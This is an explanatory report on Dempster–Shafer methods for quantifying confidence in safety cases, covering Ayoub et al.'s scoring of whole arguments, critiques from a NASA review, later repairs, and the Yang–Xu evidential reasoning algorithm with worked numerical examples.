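# Dempster–Shafer Confidence Methods for Safety Cases: Ayoub et al., Nair et al. and the Yang–Xu Algorithm

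## Safety cases and how belief in them is expressed in numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system such as a reactor, an aircraft or an insulin pump is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Someone other than the author then has to decide how far to believe the argument, which is hard because the evidence is never complete and few of the steps from evidence to conclusion are proofs.

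Dempster–Shafer confidence methods calculate confidence in a safety case from a reviewer's judgements about its parts. They are named after a mathematical theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in a 1976 book. The theory allows a person to leave some belief uncommitted. This report covers two of the methods. Ayoub, Chang and colleagues score a whole argument in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* (2013), while Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues score one item of evidence at a time in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (2014). *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) also covers rival methods built on Bayesian networks, which link claims through conditional probabilities.

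### Who writes a safety case and who judges it

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, connects their development to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The rail, aviation, automotive, medical and defence industries have since adopted them.

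The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes the safety case. Under a British nuclear site licence, the licensee must produce it, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess it using guides such as ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). Makers of medical devices also submit their cases to a regulator. AI developers are at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

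Someone who writes a safety case and wants it approved has reason to find its argument convincing. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, give confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as reasons to bring in outside reviewers. Outsiders can have the same bias, though. The standard cautionary tale is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Its safety case had missed the design flaws that destroyed it, and Ayoub and colleagues blame a belief shared by the people who wrote the case and those who reviewed it that the aircraft was safe because it had flown safely for years.

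They also cite psychological research in which people were bad at drawing complex inferences from uncertain sources. They propose asking the reviewer for opinions only about the basic pieces of the argument, which must first be made visible, and combining those opinions by calculation.

### Goal Structuring Notation and the confidence argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for safety arguments, and the most widely used one. An argument about an insulin pump, cut down to three nodes, might look like this:

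- **Goal** (a claim): the pump adequately mitigates the risk of delivering too much insulin.
- **Strategy** (the way the author supports the claim): argue over every mode in which the pump delivers insulin.
- **Evidence** (in GSN's own vocabulary, a "solution"): the test report covering all delivery modes.

Arrows run down from the goal to the strategy and on to the evidence, and each means "supported by". A real case would put sub-goals between the strategy and the evidence, one for each delivery mode, and break those down until every claim rested on a document. Side nodes hold context and assumptions, such as the list of delivery modes. If that list omits a mode, the argument is incomplete, however good the tests were.

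GSN has no built-in way to work out how much confidence the diagram deserves. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that even the logical reading of a branch depends on expert judgement. Either of two boxes under a goal may be enough to support it, or the goal may need both.

Evidence can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to the pump. The testers may have run an old version of the software, or the test oracle, the standard for deciding which outputs are correct, may be faulty. Engineers used to address such worries inside the safety argument, which often became long and poorly organized as a result. In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed splitting it in two. The safety argument keeps only claims about the system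 and its hazards, and a separate confidence argument gives the reasons to trust the safety argument's evidence and inferences. A black rectangle on an arrow in the diagram, called an "assurance claim point", marks each place where the confidence argument attaches to the safety argument.

Their worked example is also an insulin pump, and one entry in its confidence argument considers whether the word processor could have corrupted the pump's design document. They answer that there are no field reports of such faults, and that testing the finished pump would reveal a discrepancy anyway. Confidence arguments operate at this level of detail, which is why a reviewer looking for the main hazards would not want one in the same diagram.

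Hawkins and colleagues wrote their confidence arguments in words and left numbers to "those who believe that quantification can reap further utility". It is still an open question whether it can. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of them weighed the evidence with confirmation theory, a formal account of how strongly evidence supports a claim. The two found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the outputs directly useful.

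### Why a single probability falls short

Suppose two reviewers must each give a single probability that the pump's test report is sufficient for its claim. The first has studied the report and found the considerations for and against about equal. The second could not open the file. Both will probably write 0.5, so a reader cannot tell from the number whether the evidence is evenly balanced or the reviewer does not know. This difference affects what should happen next, because the first reviewer has found a problem with the evidence, whereas the second just needs a working copy of the report.

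Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, the survey on which Ayoub and colleagues draw, trace the problem to two assumptions in ordinary probability. The first is that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 1. An expert who gives 0.3 to the claim that a certain component caused a failure also gives 0.7 to the claim that it did not, whether or not the expert has any evidence for that. The second is that probability should be spread evenly over possibilities one knows nothing about. If two other components might have failed and the expert knows nothing about either, each still receives a precise probability of 0.35.

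This is an objection to using one number, and it doesn't follow that probability theory has no answer. A Bayesian can draw a whole curve over the possible values of the probability, flat for the reviewer who knows nothing and sharply peaked for the one with a lot of balanced evidence. Herd and colleagues use a relative of Dempster–Shafer theory, called subjective logic, in which the two descriptions translate into each other. With $r$ favourable and $s$ unfavourable observations, and the usual setting for a yes-or-no question, the uncommitted share of belief is

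$$u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

With no observations, $u$ is 1, and with 50 observations on each side it is about 0.02. The average of the corresponding probability curve is 0.5 in both cases, so a single figure does not show the difference in uncertainty between the two reviewers. Dempster–Shafer methods give safety engineers a simple way to record that uncertainty without drawing a curve.

### Mass and uncertainty

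The theory starts from a set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. For a piece of a safety argument, Ayoub and colleagues use two: the piece is *sufficient* for its role, or it is *insufficient*. The reviewer has a total belief of 1 to distribute. Each share is called a mass, and the reviewer may give it to a single hypothesis or to a set of hypotheses left undecided. Write $S$ for {sufficient}, $I$ for {insufficient} and $U$ for the set holding both. The masses must satisfy

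$$m(S) + m(I) + m(U) = 1,$$

with each of them between 0 and 1. The empty set gets no mass, because one of the two hypotheses has to be true.

The mass $m(U)$ is the uncertainty, the belief that the reviewer has committed to neither side. The theory does not require the reviewer to split it equally between them. The two reviewers of the test report now assign different masses. In the order sufficient, insufficient, uncertain, the first gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the second gives (0, 0, 1).

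Most judgements fall between these. A reviewer might give (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The belief committed to "sufficient" is then 0.5, and it would rise to 0.8 if all the uncertainty were resolved in favour of "sufficient". In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, an introduction for builders of medical expert systems, Gordon and Shortliffe treat 0.5 and 0.8 as the ends of an interval whose width, 0.3, measures how much the evidence leaves undecided.

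Ayoub and colleagues also want separate figures for $S$ and $I$ because they hope these will counteract confirmation bias, a concern that goes back to the Nimrod. A reviewer who must put a number on insufficiency has to look for grounds for it. Asking only about insufficiency would risk the opposite bias, so they ask about both.

### Dempster's rule

Claims usually have more than one support, so the method needs a way to merge two sets of masses. Dempster's rule is the standard formula. It multiplies every mass from the first source by every mass from the second, and assigns each product to whatever the two hypotheses have in common. "Sufficient" and "sufficient" have "sufficient" in common. So do "sufficient" and "undecided", because the undecided set contains both possibilities. "Sufficient" and "insufficient" have nothing in common, and the total of those contradictory products is the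 conflict, $K$:

$$K = m_1(S)\,m_2(I) + m_1(I)\,m_2(S).$$

The rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by $1-K$, so that the masses add up to 1 again:

$$m(S) = \frac{m_1(S)\,m_2(S) + m_1(S)\,m_2(U) + m_1(U)\,m_2(S)}{1-K}$$

$$m(I) = \frac{m_1(I)\,m_2(I) + m_1(I)\,m_2(U) + m_1(U)\,m_2(I)}{1-K}$$

$$m(U) = \frac{m_1(U)\,m_2(U)}{1-K}$$

An example from Ayoub and colleagues concerns the claim that a certain hazard has a probability below one in a million. Two items support it. One is a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from the hazard to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and the reviewer gives it (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The other is a set of test results, with (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). There are nine products:

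| | Tests: sufficient (0.5) | Tests: insufficient (0.2) | Tests: undecided (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault tree: sufficient (0.7)** | 0.35, sufficient | 0.14, conflict | 0.21, sufficient |
| **Fault tree: insufficient (0.1)** | 0.05, conflict | 0.02, insufficient | 0.03, insufficient |
| **Fault tree: undecided (0.2)** | 0.10, sufficient | 0.04, insufficient | 0.06, undecided |

The conflict is 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19, so the other sums are divided by 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. The products for "sufficient" add up to 0.66, which gives 0.66/0.81 = 0.815. The products for "insufficient" add up to 0.09, which gives 0.111, and the remaining 0.06 gives an uncertainty of 0.074.

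The combined belief in sufficiency, 0.815, is higher than the belief from either source alone, and the combined uncertainty is well below the original 0.2 and 0.3. Under this rule, two moderately good reasons for the same conclusion support it more strongly together than either does alone. A source that provides no evidence either way, (0, 0, 1), leaves the other source's masses unchanged.

Some of the rise in this example comes from the rescaling. Before the division, the figure for "sufficient" was 0.66, which is below the fault tree's 0.7. Yager's variant of the rule, one of several that Sentz and Ferson survey, adds the conflict to the uncertainty instead of discarding it. On the same inputs it would give (0.66, 0.09, 0.25), a less favourable result. The choice between the two rules is a judgement about what disagreement means and can't be settled by calculation. Gordon and Shortliffe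 report that Shafer had no conclusive argument for Dempster's rule and said only that it seemed to reflect the pooling of evidence.

The rule also assumes that the sources are independent, meaning they rest on distinct bodies of information. Entering the same fault tree analysis twice, as if it were two sources, adds no information but raises the belief in sufficiency from 0.7 to 0.895. Entering it five times raises the belief to 0.996.

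No reviewer would knowingly count the same evidence twice, but partial overlap is much harder to spot. If the analysts built the fault tree from the same design document that the testers used to choose their tests, an error in the document undermines both, yet the combination rule still raises confidence when they agree. Ayoub and colleagues call the independence requirement one of the main limitations of their method and accept that many safety arguments do not meet it.

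### Two questions, two methods

Ayoub and colleagues assess whether a whole argument is sufficient. The reviewer assigns masses to each item of evidence, and the calculation carries them up the GSN diagram to the top goal. It uses Dempster's rule where each support covers the entire claim, and also uses weighted averages where some cover only part of it.

Nair and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether an item of evidence deserves trust for the claim it supports. Their running example is a hazard log, which a developer cites to show that the team has identified and recorded every hazard of a system. The assessor judges factors such as the tools used to compile the log and the competence of the people who compiled it. The Yang–Xu evidential reasoning algorithm then combines these judgments, using a scale of grades and a weight for each factor's importance. Both methods rest on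 Dempster–Shafer theory, but only Nair and colleagues use this algorithm.

A reviewer could in principle use a confidence argument with the calculation of Ayoub and colleagues. The calculation begins with the reviewer's scores for the evidence, and they tell the reviewer to consult a confidence argument, or any available measure of confidence, before giving those scores.

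## Ayoub et al.: scoring a whole safety argument

Ayoub and colleagues designed their method with regulators in mind. The US Food and Drug Administration was preparing to ask makers of some medical devices for safety cases, which reviewers would have to judge. A reviewer who trusts the manufacturer's reputation, or who knows that earlier devices did well, may notice only the facts that support a favorable judgment. Ayoub and colleagues score sufficiency and insufficiency separately to counter this confirmation bias, the failing they see in the Nimrod safety case.

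There is little evidence that this reduces the bias. Ayoub et al. write that preliminary experience with the method showed the expected benefit, but they report no data and no comparison with reviewers who gave a single score.

### From the evidence up to the top goal

Before scoring, the reviewer makes sure that the argument has no circular reasoning, unsupported goals, missing context or contradictory assumptions. Ayoub and colleagues recommend Tim Kelly's step-by-step review procedure for this. The reviewer then gives each item of evidence its three masses, judged against the goal the item supports.

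After that, the calculation works its way up the diagram. At each claim, it combines the masses of the supports, scales the result down if they leave part of the claim uncovered, and passes it to the claim above. Ayoub et al. call this stage automatic, but only the arithmetic is automatic, because the reviewer still has to decide how each claim's supports relate to each other and how much they leave out. In the paper's example, those decisions matter more than the evidence scores.

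### Four kinds of support

Suppose formal verification and testing both support a claim that a system meets ten safety requirements. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the system meets a requirement. Ayoub and colleagues distinguish four cases by how much of the claim each item of evidence covers. The results below assume that the reviewer gives verification (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and testing (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the same scores as for the fault tree and the tests in the earlier example of Dempster's rule.

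| Kind of support | Verification covers | Testing covers | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alternative** | 1–10 | 1–10 | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| **Disjoint** | 1–3 | 4–10 | 0.560 | 0.170 | 0.270 |
| **Overlap** | 1–4 | 4–10 | 0.591 | 0.161 | 0.247 |
| **Containment** | 1–4 | 1–10 | 0.626 | 0.164 | 0.210 |

One formula covers all four. Let $w_V$ be the number of requirements that only verification covers, $w_T$ the number that only testing covers, and $w_B$ the number that both cover. Dempster's rule supplies the masses $m_B$ for the shared part, and a weighted average does the rest:

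$$m(X) = \frac{w_V\,m_V(X) + w_B\,m_B(X) + w_T\,m_T(X)}{w_V + w_B + w_T},$$

where $X$ stands for $S$, $I$ or $U$. With alternative support only $w_B$ is above zero, so Dempster's rule acts alone. With disjoint support $w_B$ is zero, which leaves a plain weighted average.

Depending on the choice, the same two scores combine to give 0.815 or 0.560. Dempster's rule can give a claim a higher score than either of its supports, whereas an average is always between theirs.

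The reviewer can't always tell the kind of support from the main boxes of the diagram. In another example from Ayoub et al., the claim that some hardware has no systematic flaw rests on tests and on an established design. Each seems to cover the whole claim, so the support looks alternative. But a side node records the assumption that the tests will reveal all miswiring and misconfiguration. A reviewer who thinks the tests catch only 80% of these faults should treat the support as containment, with testing covering 0.8 of the claim.

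Splitting an item into pieces also assumes that belief in the whole item equals belief in each piece. Ayoub and colleagues justify this by noting that the same test set-up produced all the results. That is reasonable for test quality, but a claim about seven requirements is still harder to satisfy than a claim about one. When three or more supports overlap irregularly, the answer also depends on the order in which the reviewer applies the two rules. Ayoub and colleagues leave that case for future work.

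### Missing support and the three-hazard example

When the supports don't cover all of a claim, Ayoub and colleagues treat the gap as an extra support with masses (0, 0, 1), meaning complete uncertainty, and include it in the average. If the existing supports cover a share $c$ of the claim, this multiplies both $m(S)$ and $m(I)$ by $c$ and assigns the remaining mass to uncertainty.

Their main example has a top goal stating that all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated. The list names three hazards. Formal verification shows that the first is gone, with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the fault tree and the tests together support the claim that the second has a probability below one in a million. Nothing addresses the third. Their imagined reviewer finds four gaps:

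- The justification for the one-in-a-million limit covers only 80% of cases, so the second hazard's score shrinks by 0.8.
- The argument addresses two of the three listed hazards, which gives a factor of 2/3.
- Mitigating hazards one by one does not deal with several occurring together, which the reviewer gives a 30% probability. The factor is 0.7.
- The list itself omits three further hazards, so it covers 3/6 of what it should.

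| Stage | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hazard | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Second hazard, by Dempster's rule | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Second hazard, after the factor 0.8 | 0.652 | 0.089 | 0.259 |
| Average of the two hazards | 0.726 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| After the factor 2/3 | 0.484 | 0.063 | 0.453 |
| **Top goal, after 0.7 and 3/6** | **0.169** | **0.022** | **0.809** |

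Ayoub et al. expect a reviewer to reject this argument because the uncertainty is so high relative to the belief in sufficiency. They add that the manufacturer can use the calculation to find the weak spots, beginning with the third hazard.

Without the four factors, the top goal would score 0.807 sufficient, 0.106 insufficient and 0.087 uncertain. The whole fall from 0.807 to 0.169 therefore comes from the reviewer's estimates of coverage. Even perfect evidence, (1, 0, 0) for every item, would raise the top goal's sufficient score only to 0.21.

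Two of these estimates are simple counts, and together they show that the argument deals with two of six hazards. The 0.7 is harder to defend because it uses the probability of several hazards occurring together as the share of a claim that lacks support, and these are different quantities. The 3/6 also assumes that the reviewer knows exactly how many hazards the list omits. Ayoub and colleagues admit that a reviewer may suspect omissions without being able to count them, and they leave this problem for later too.

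Belief in insufficiency has dropped from 0.106 to 0.022, even though the reviewer has discovered four hazards that the argument does not address, because the scaling treats every gap as ignorance. The method allows a reviewer with a firmer opinion to put some mass on "insufficient" for the missing part, which is probably the right choice in a case like this one.

### Repeated evidence and contradictory evidence

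Counting the same fault tree twice raises belief from 0.7 to 0.895, but how much this distorts the top score depends on where it happens in the argument. If the tests in the three-hazard example only repeated what the fault tree had shown, belief for the second hazard should be 0.7 instead of 0.815, and the unscaled top score should be 0.75 instead of 0.807. The error is smaller in the top score because that score averages over the hazards. It would be larger if several overlapping sources all supported the top goal directly.

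Dempster's rule also has a problem with conflicting sources. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while a second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The rule discards the products of contradictory diagnoses and leaves the tumour with a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Ayoub and colleagues say in one sentence that they avoid this problem because their sets $S$, $I$ and $U$ "are not independent".

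This is partly right. Zadeh's result requires a third hypothesis that both sources consider unlikely, and their method has none, since $U$ is the other two taken together. But if one source gives (1, 0, 0) and another gives (0, 1, 0), the conflict is 1 and the rule divides by zero. With (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.01, 0.99, 0), the rule discards 98% of the mass and returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which shows no uncertainty even though the sources almost completely disagree. Reviewers can avoid the undefined case by always assigning a little mass to $U$, but the procedure does not include this step.

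### The NASA review

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques for NASA. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, and one uses weighted averages. For each technique, they looked for evidence that its output is a suitable basis for deciding whether to put a system into service. They also reproduced the published example where they could, and varied it in search of an implausible result. They kept the original scores and rules as far as possible, so that nobody could blame an implausible result on misuse of the technique.

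They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. A counterexample does not show that a technique usually goes wrong, but they argue that the proposers bear the burden of proof and that one worked example with a plausible answer does not meet it.

For the method of Ayoub and colleagues, they took the example without the missing-support factors and enlarged it to 21 hazards. Formal verification supports each of the first twenty, with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the fault tree and tests support the last. The top goal scores

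$$\frac{20 \times 0.8 + 0.815}{21} = 0.801.$$

They then supposed that somebody had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover, so the proof for hazard 20 does not show what it was meant to. Its score becomes (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), but the top goal falls only to 0.765. In another variant, operating history shows that hazard 21 occurs far more often than its limit allows. Adding this evidence as a third source cuts that hazard's sufficiency from 0.815 to 0.326, but the top goal still scores 0.777. Uncertainty stays below 0.1 throughout.

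Ayoub and colleagues state no threshold for acceptance, so Graydon and Holloway use the closest substitute, the remark about uncertainty being high relative to sufficiency. Every variant passes that test, including the system with a hazard known to be out of control. The arithmetic is correct, and the objection is serious because, with $n$ equally weighted hazards, no single hazard can change the top score by more than $1/n$. A fatal gap therefore gets easier to miss as the number of hazards grows.

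### Arguments that one failed premise defeats

The top goal in this example covers *all* identified hazards, so one unmitigated hazard makes it false. A weighted average is an odd rule for such a claim. Ayoub and colleagues knew of an alternative, the Dempster–Shafer method that Cyra and Górski published in 2008 for arguments they call trust cases. That method has rules for alternative support, disjoint support, and arguments in which the failure of a single premise defeats the conclusion.

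Ayoub and colleagues deliberately left out that last group. They believe that every premise of a safety case should contribute something to the conclusion, and that no single premise should be able to defeat the whole argument. If one can, they add, the reviewer can check that premise and, if it fails, reject the argument without calculating anything.

The advice about checking is sensible and partly answers the NASA review, because a reviewer who followed it would have stopped at hazard 20. But Ayoub et al. do not include this check in their written procedure, and their belief that no premise can be decisive does not fit their top goal.

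Cyra and Górski's rule has the opposite problem from averaging, which barely lowers confidence when there is a fatal gap. When a conclusion needs every premise, the rule multiplies the beliefs in them, so many small doubts can greatly reduce confidence. A plain product over the 21 hazards above, with no evidence undermined, would be about 0.009. Graydon and Holloway tested the pair's own software on an argument with twenty hazards. They entered certainty about the mitigation of four, very high confidence in thirteen and high confidence in three, and the software returned very low confidence that the system was safe. It gave the same answer for a system with almost no evidence about one hazard and certainty about the other nineteen, so its output did not distinguish a fatal gap from ordinary imperfection.

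Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical assessments among the twelve techniques: an experiment by Cyra and Górski and a survey by Nair and colleagues. In Cyra and Górski's experiment, 31 Master's students assessed small arguments on a verbal scale. Their judgements differed from the formulas' results by between 0.66 and 1.10 steps of the scale, about as much as they differed from their own answers when they repeated an assessment. The result is encouraging but weak, because Cyra and Górski also used the same data to calibrate the formulas.

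### Merging hazards

The other NASA objection is that the score depends on how analysts count hazards. In the 21-hazard argument with the faulty proof, analysts could redefine the first nineteen hazards as one broad hazard without changing the system or the evidence about it. Graydon and Holloway report that this lowers the top score from 0.765 to 0.079, with an uncertainty of 0.868, which makes an acceptable argument unacceptable.

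The 0.079 is an arithmetical mistake. Three hazards remain, with sufficiency scores of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, and equal weights give

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815}{3} = 0.555.$$

Insufficiency comes to 0.370 and uncertainty to 0.075. The 2016 report's figures match the same sums divided by 21, the old number of hazards. Dividing by 21 treats the eighteen hazards that no longer exist as missing support, which causes the high uncertainty in the report.

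A smaller objection is that relabelling still lowers sufficiency from 0.765 to 0.555 and raises insufficiency from 0.139 to 0.370, which is a large effect for a change of labels. But uncertainty remains low, so the informal test that passed the first version would not clearly reject the second, and the reported reversal of the verdict doesn't hold. The equal weights cause the remaining difference. If the merged hazard had a weight of 19, sufficiency would be 0.765 again. Graydon and Holloway also suspect the weights, and found no guidance on choosing them in the papers they surveyed, beyond examples with equal weights. Choosing them would still require a defensible measure of how much each hazard matters.

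### Replies and repairs

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) defend their own method, which uses ordinary probabilities, in response to the NASA review. They used to multiply confidence in the subclaims, but no longer recommend this for general use because confidence in the top claim was always very low. For claims that divide into separate parts, they now average, as Ayoub and colleagues do, so one weak part among twenty would barely lower their score either.

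Their defence is that reviewers must first establish that the argument is logically sound, with every subclaim judged true and every serious objection resolved. A hazard with a worthless proof fails at that stage, before any averaging. This makes the check that Ayoub and colleagues mention in passing compulsory. It deals with the gross failures in the NASA examples, but the basic decision to accept or reject no longer depends on the number.

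They call the hazard-scope case contrived. In their version, two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They reply that an argument usually divides naturally, and that confidence in the pieces would change with the division, since a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole. This reply works for a test campaign but is less convincing for nineteen hazards that each have their own proof, because describing them separately doesn't weaken any of the proofs.

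Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, instead use a Bayesian network that counts the system as safe only if every identified hazard is mitigated. For an argument with 20 hazards, modelled on the NASA one, belief in safety is 0.56 with all the evidence in place and 0.057 when the evidence for one hazard is missing. With only two hazards and the evidence for one missing, it is 0.08, so the number of hazards makes little difference once there is a serious gap. The drawback is that an argument with no known fault and very high inputs scores only 0.56. Nešić et al. accept that any threshold for acceptance would have to depend on the system's complexity.

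Within Dempster–Shafer theory, researchers at LAAS, a French laboratory, have continued to work on the rules for combining premises.

 

*Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (Wang, Guiochet and colleagues, 2019) derives new rules for arguments with one, two or any number of premises. The group's summary, LAAS's *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*, explains that premises may complement or duplicate each other, which is close to the distinction between disjoint and alternative support. Wang and colleagues validated the rules with a sensitivity analysis, which they call preliminary. Such an analysis shows how the output changes with the inputs, but not whether the output is right.

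Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, address the difficulty with "all" more directly. They write the link between premises and conclusion as logical expressions, assign Dempster–Shafer masses to each expression, and derive the formula for the conclusion from those. A goal that needs every premise then gets a different formula from a goal that any one premise can support. They also offer a purely qualitative version that replaces the numerical masses.

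## The Yang–Xu algorithm: combining weighted and incomplete judgements

The Yang–Xu algorithm, which Nair and colleagues use to score evidence, comes from research on decisions with many criteria, such as choosing a supplier or a ship design.

The usual textbook example is assessing a motorcycle. Its "operation" is hard to grade directly, so the assessor divides it into handling, transmission and brakes, and divides the brakes into stopping power, braking stability and feel at control. An expert might be 30% confident that the stopping power is average and 60% confident that it is good, leaving 10% unassigned. The algorithm combines such partial judgements into a judgement of the brakes, and then of the whole operation.

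Jian-Bo Yang and M. G. Singh published the original version in 1994, and Yang published a related paper with P. Sen the same year. Yang and Dong-Ling Xu published a revised algorithm in 2002, in *On the evidential reasoning algorithm for multiple attribute decision analysis under uncertainty*. Jiao and Geng report in *Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm for Multiple Attribute Decision* (2019) that later users abandoned the original for the 2002 version. The revision mainly changed how the algorithm treats belief that the assessor has not assigned to any grade.

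### Grades, beliefs and weights

The assessor needs a scale of $N$ grades, $H_1$ to $H_N$, running from worst to best. The grades must not overlap and must cover every possibility. Nair and colleagues use five grades for their questions about evidence: Definitely not, No, Maybe, Yes and Absolutely.

For each factor $i$, the assessor gives every grade $H_n$ a degree of belief $\beta_{n,i}$ between 0 and 1. The beliefs for one factor add up to at most 1. If they add up to less than 1, the assessment is incomplete, and the shortfall is the assessor's doubt.

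Each factor also has a weight $w_i$, its importance relative to the others. An assessor who considers one factor twice as important as another can enter 2 and 1, or 10 and 5, because the algorithm first divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. The weight does not measure how much of a claim the factor covers, as a weight does in the method of Ayoub and colleagues.

Measurements can go into the same calculation. *Methods and apparatus for decision making*, a patent application by Yang and Xu (2003), gives the example of an engine for which 38 miles per gallon counts as average and 44 as good. A figure of 42 is two-thirds of the way from average to good, so it counts as 67% good and 33% average. A safety assessor could convert years of experience in the same way, after deciding how many years correspond to each grade.

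### The equations

The algorithm first divides each factor's total mass of 1 into three kinds:

$$m_i(H_n) = w_i\,\beta_{n,i}, \qquad d_i = w_i\Big(1-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\beta_{n,i}\Big), \qquad r_i = 1-w_i.$$

The first is the weighted belief in each grade, and $d_i$ is the weighted doubt. $r_i$ is the mass that the algorithm holds back because factor $i$ is only one of several. Yang, Xu and colleagues call it "indecisiveness" in *Evidence Theory and Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis*, but "reserved mass" is easier to tell apart from doubt.

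It then combines two factors with Dempster's rule. Belief in one grade contradicts belief in any other grade, so the conflict is

$$K = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t\neq n} m_1(H_n)\,m_2(H_t).$$

Doubt and reserved mass are both compatible with every grade, which gives

$$m(H_n)=\frac{m_1(H_n)m_2(H_n)+m_1(H_n)(d_2+r_2)+(d_1+r_1)m_2(H_n)}{1-K}$$

$$d=\frac{d_1d_2+d_1r_2+r_1d_2}{1-K}, \qquad r=\frac{r_1r_2}{1-K}.$$

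With more than two factors, the algorithm combines this result with the third factor, then the fourth, and so on. The order makes no difference. (Anyone programming the algorithm from Huynh, Nakamori and colleagues (2006), in *Multiple-Attribute Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, should know that their formula for $r$ has a plus sign where it needs a product.)

After the last factor, the algorithm removes the reserved mass and rescales the rest:

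$$\beta_n=\frac{m(H_n)}{1-r}, \qquad \beta_D=\frac{d}{1-r}.$$

Here $\beta_n$ is the combined belief in grade $H_n$ and $\beta_D$ is the combined doubt. Together they add up to 1.

### Why the unassigned mass has two parts

If a question has a weight of 0.5, half of its mass is unassigned even when the assessor is completely certain of the answer. That half leaves room for the other answers rather than representing ignorance. Once all the answers have been combined, the room is no longer needed, so the final rescaling distributes this mass among everything else in proportion. Mass that is unassigned because of the assessor's doubt has to stay unassigned, because it represents an opinion that nobody has given. If the rescaling distributed it too, an assessor who was 50% confident in every answer would get the same result as one who was certain.

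The 1994 version kept the two parts in a single figure and had no final rescaling. Suppose an assessor answers two equally weighted questions "Absolutely", with full confidence in both. With weights of 0.5, the old procedure returns 0.75 for "Absolutely" and leaves 0.25 unassigned, although the assessor had no doubt. The 2002 version treats the 0.25 as reserved mass, divides by 0.75 and returns 1.

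Huynh and colleagues describe an earlier workaround. Users scaled the weights up until the most important factor had a weight close to 1, which made the result nearly right when all the answers agreed. But that factor could then dominate the result. In the extreme case, two equally important factors each got a weight of 1, and the method became the ordinary Dempster's rule, which handles conflicting sources poorly.

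### The hazard log worked through

Nair and colleagues illustrate the calculation with four questions about the people behind a hazard log, taken from a railway checklist:

| Factor | Question | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Is the person verifying the log different from the person who developed it? | Yes | 80% |
| Independence | Is it clear which manager the team reports to, so that somebody can confirm its independence? | Absolutely | 100% |
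| Competence | Are there records of who took part in hazard identification workshops, with their organisations and roles? | Maybe | 50% |
| Competence | Is there information on the competency of the personnel? | Yes | 80% |

The two independence questions each have a weight of 0.5. The first answer therefore puts 0.4 on "Yes", with 0.1 of doubt and 0.5 in reserve. The second puts 0.5 on "Absolutely" and has 0.5 in reserve. Their products are:

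| | Absolutely (0.5) | Reserved (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes (0.4)** | 0.20, conflict | 0.20, Yes |
| **Doubt (0.1)** | 0.05, Absolutely | 0.05, doubt |
| **Reserved (0.5)** | 0.25, Absolutely | 0.25, reserved |

The conflict is 0.20, so the algorithm divides each remaining mass by $1-0.20=0.80$. That gives 0.25 for "Yes", 0.375 for "Absolutely", 0.0625 for doubt and 0.3125 for reserved mass. Dividing the first three by $1-0.3125=0.6875$ gives 0.364 for "Yes", 0.545 for "Absolutely" and 0.091 for doubt.

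The competence questions go through the same steps. The algorithm then treats the two results as new assessments, gives each a weight of 0.5 and combines them:

| | Maybe | Yes | Absolutely | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 0.364 | 0.545 | 0.091 |
| Competence | 0.231 | 0.462 | 0 | 0.308 |
| **Both** | **0.099** | **0.452** | **0.281** | **0.168** |

"Yes" comes out highest, partly because both factors support it.

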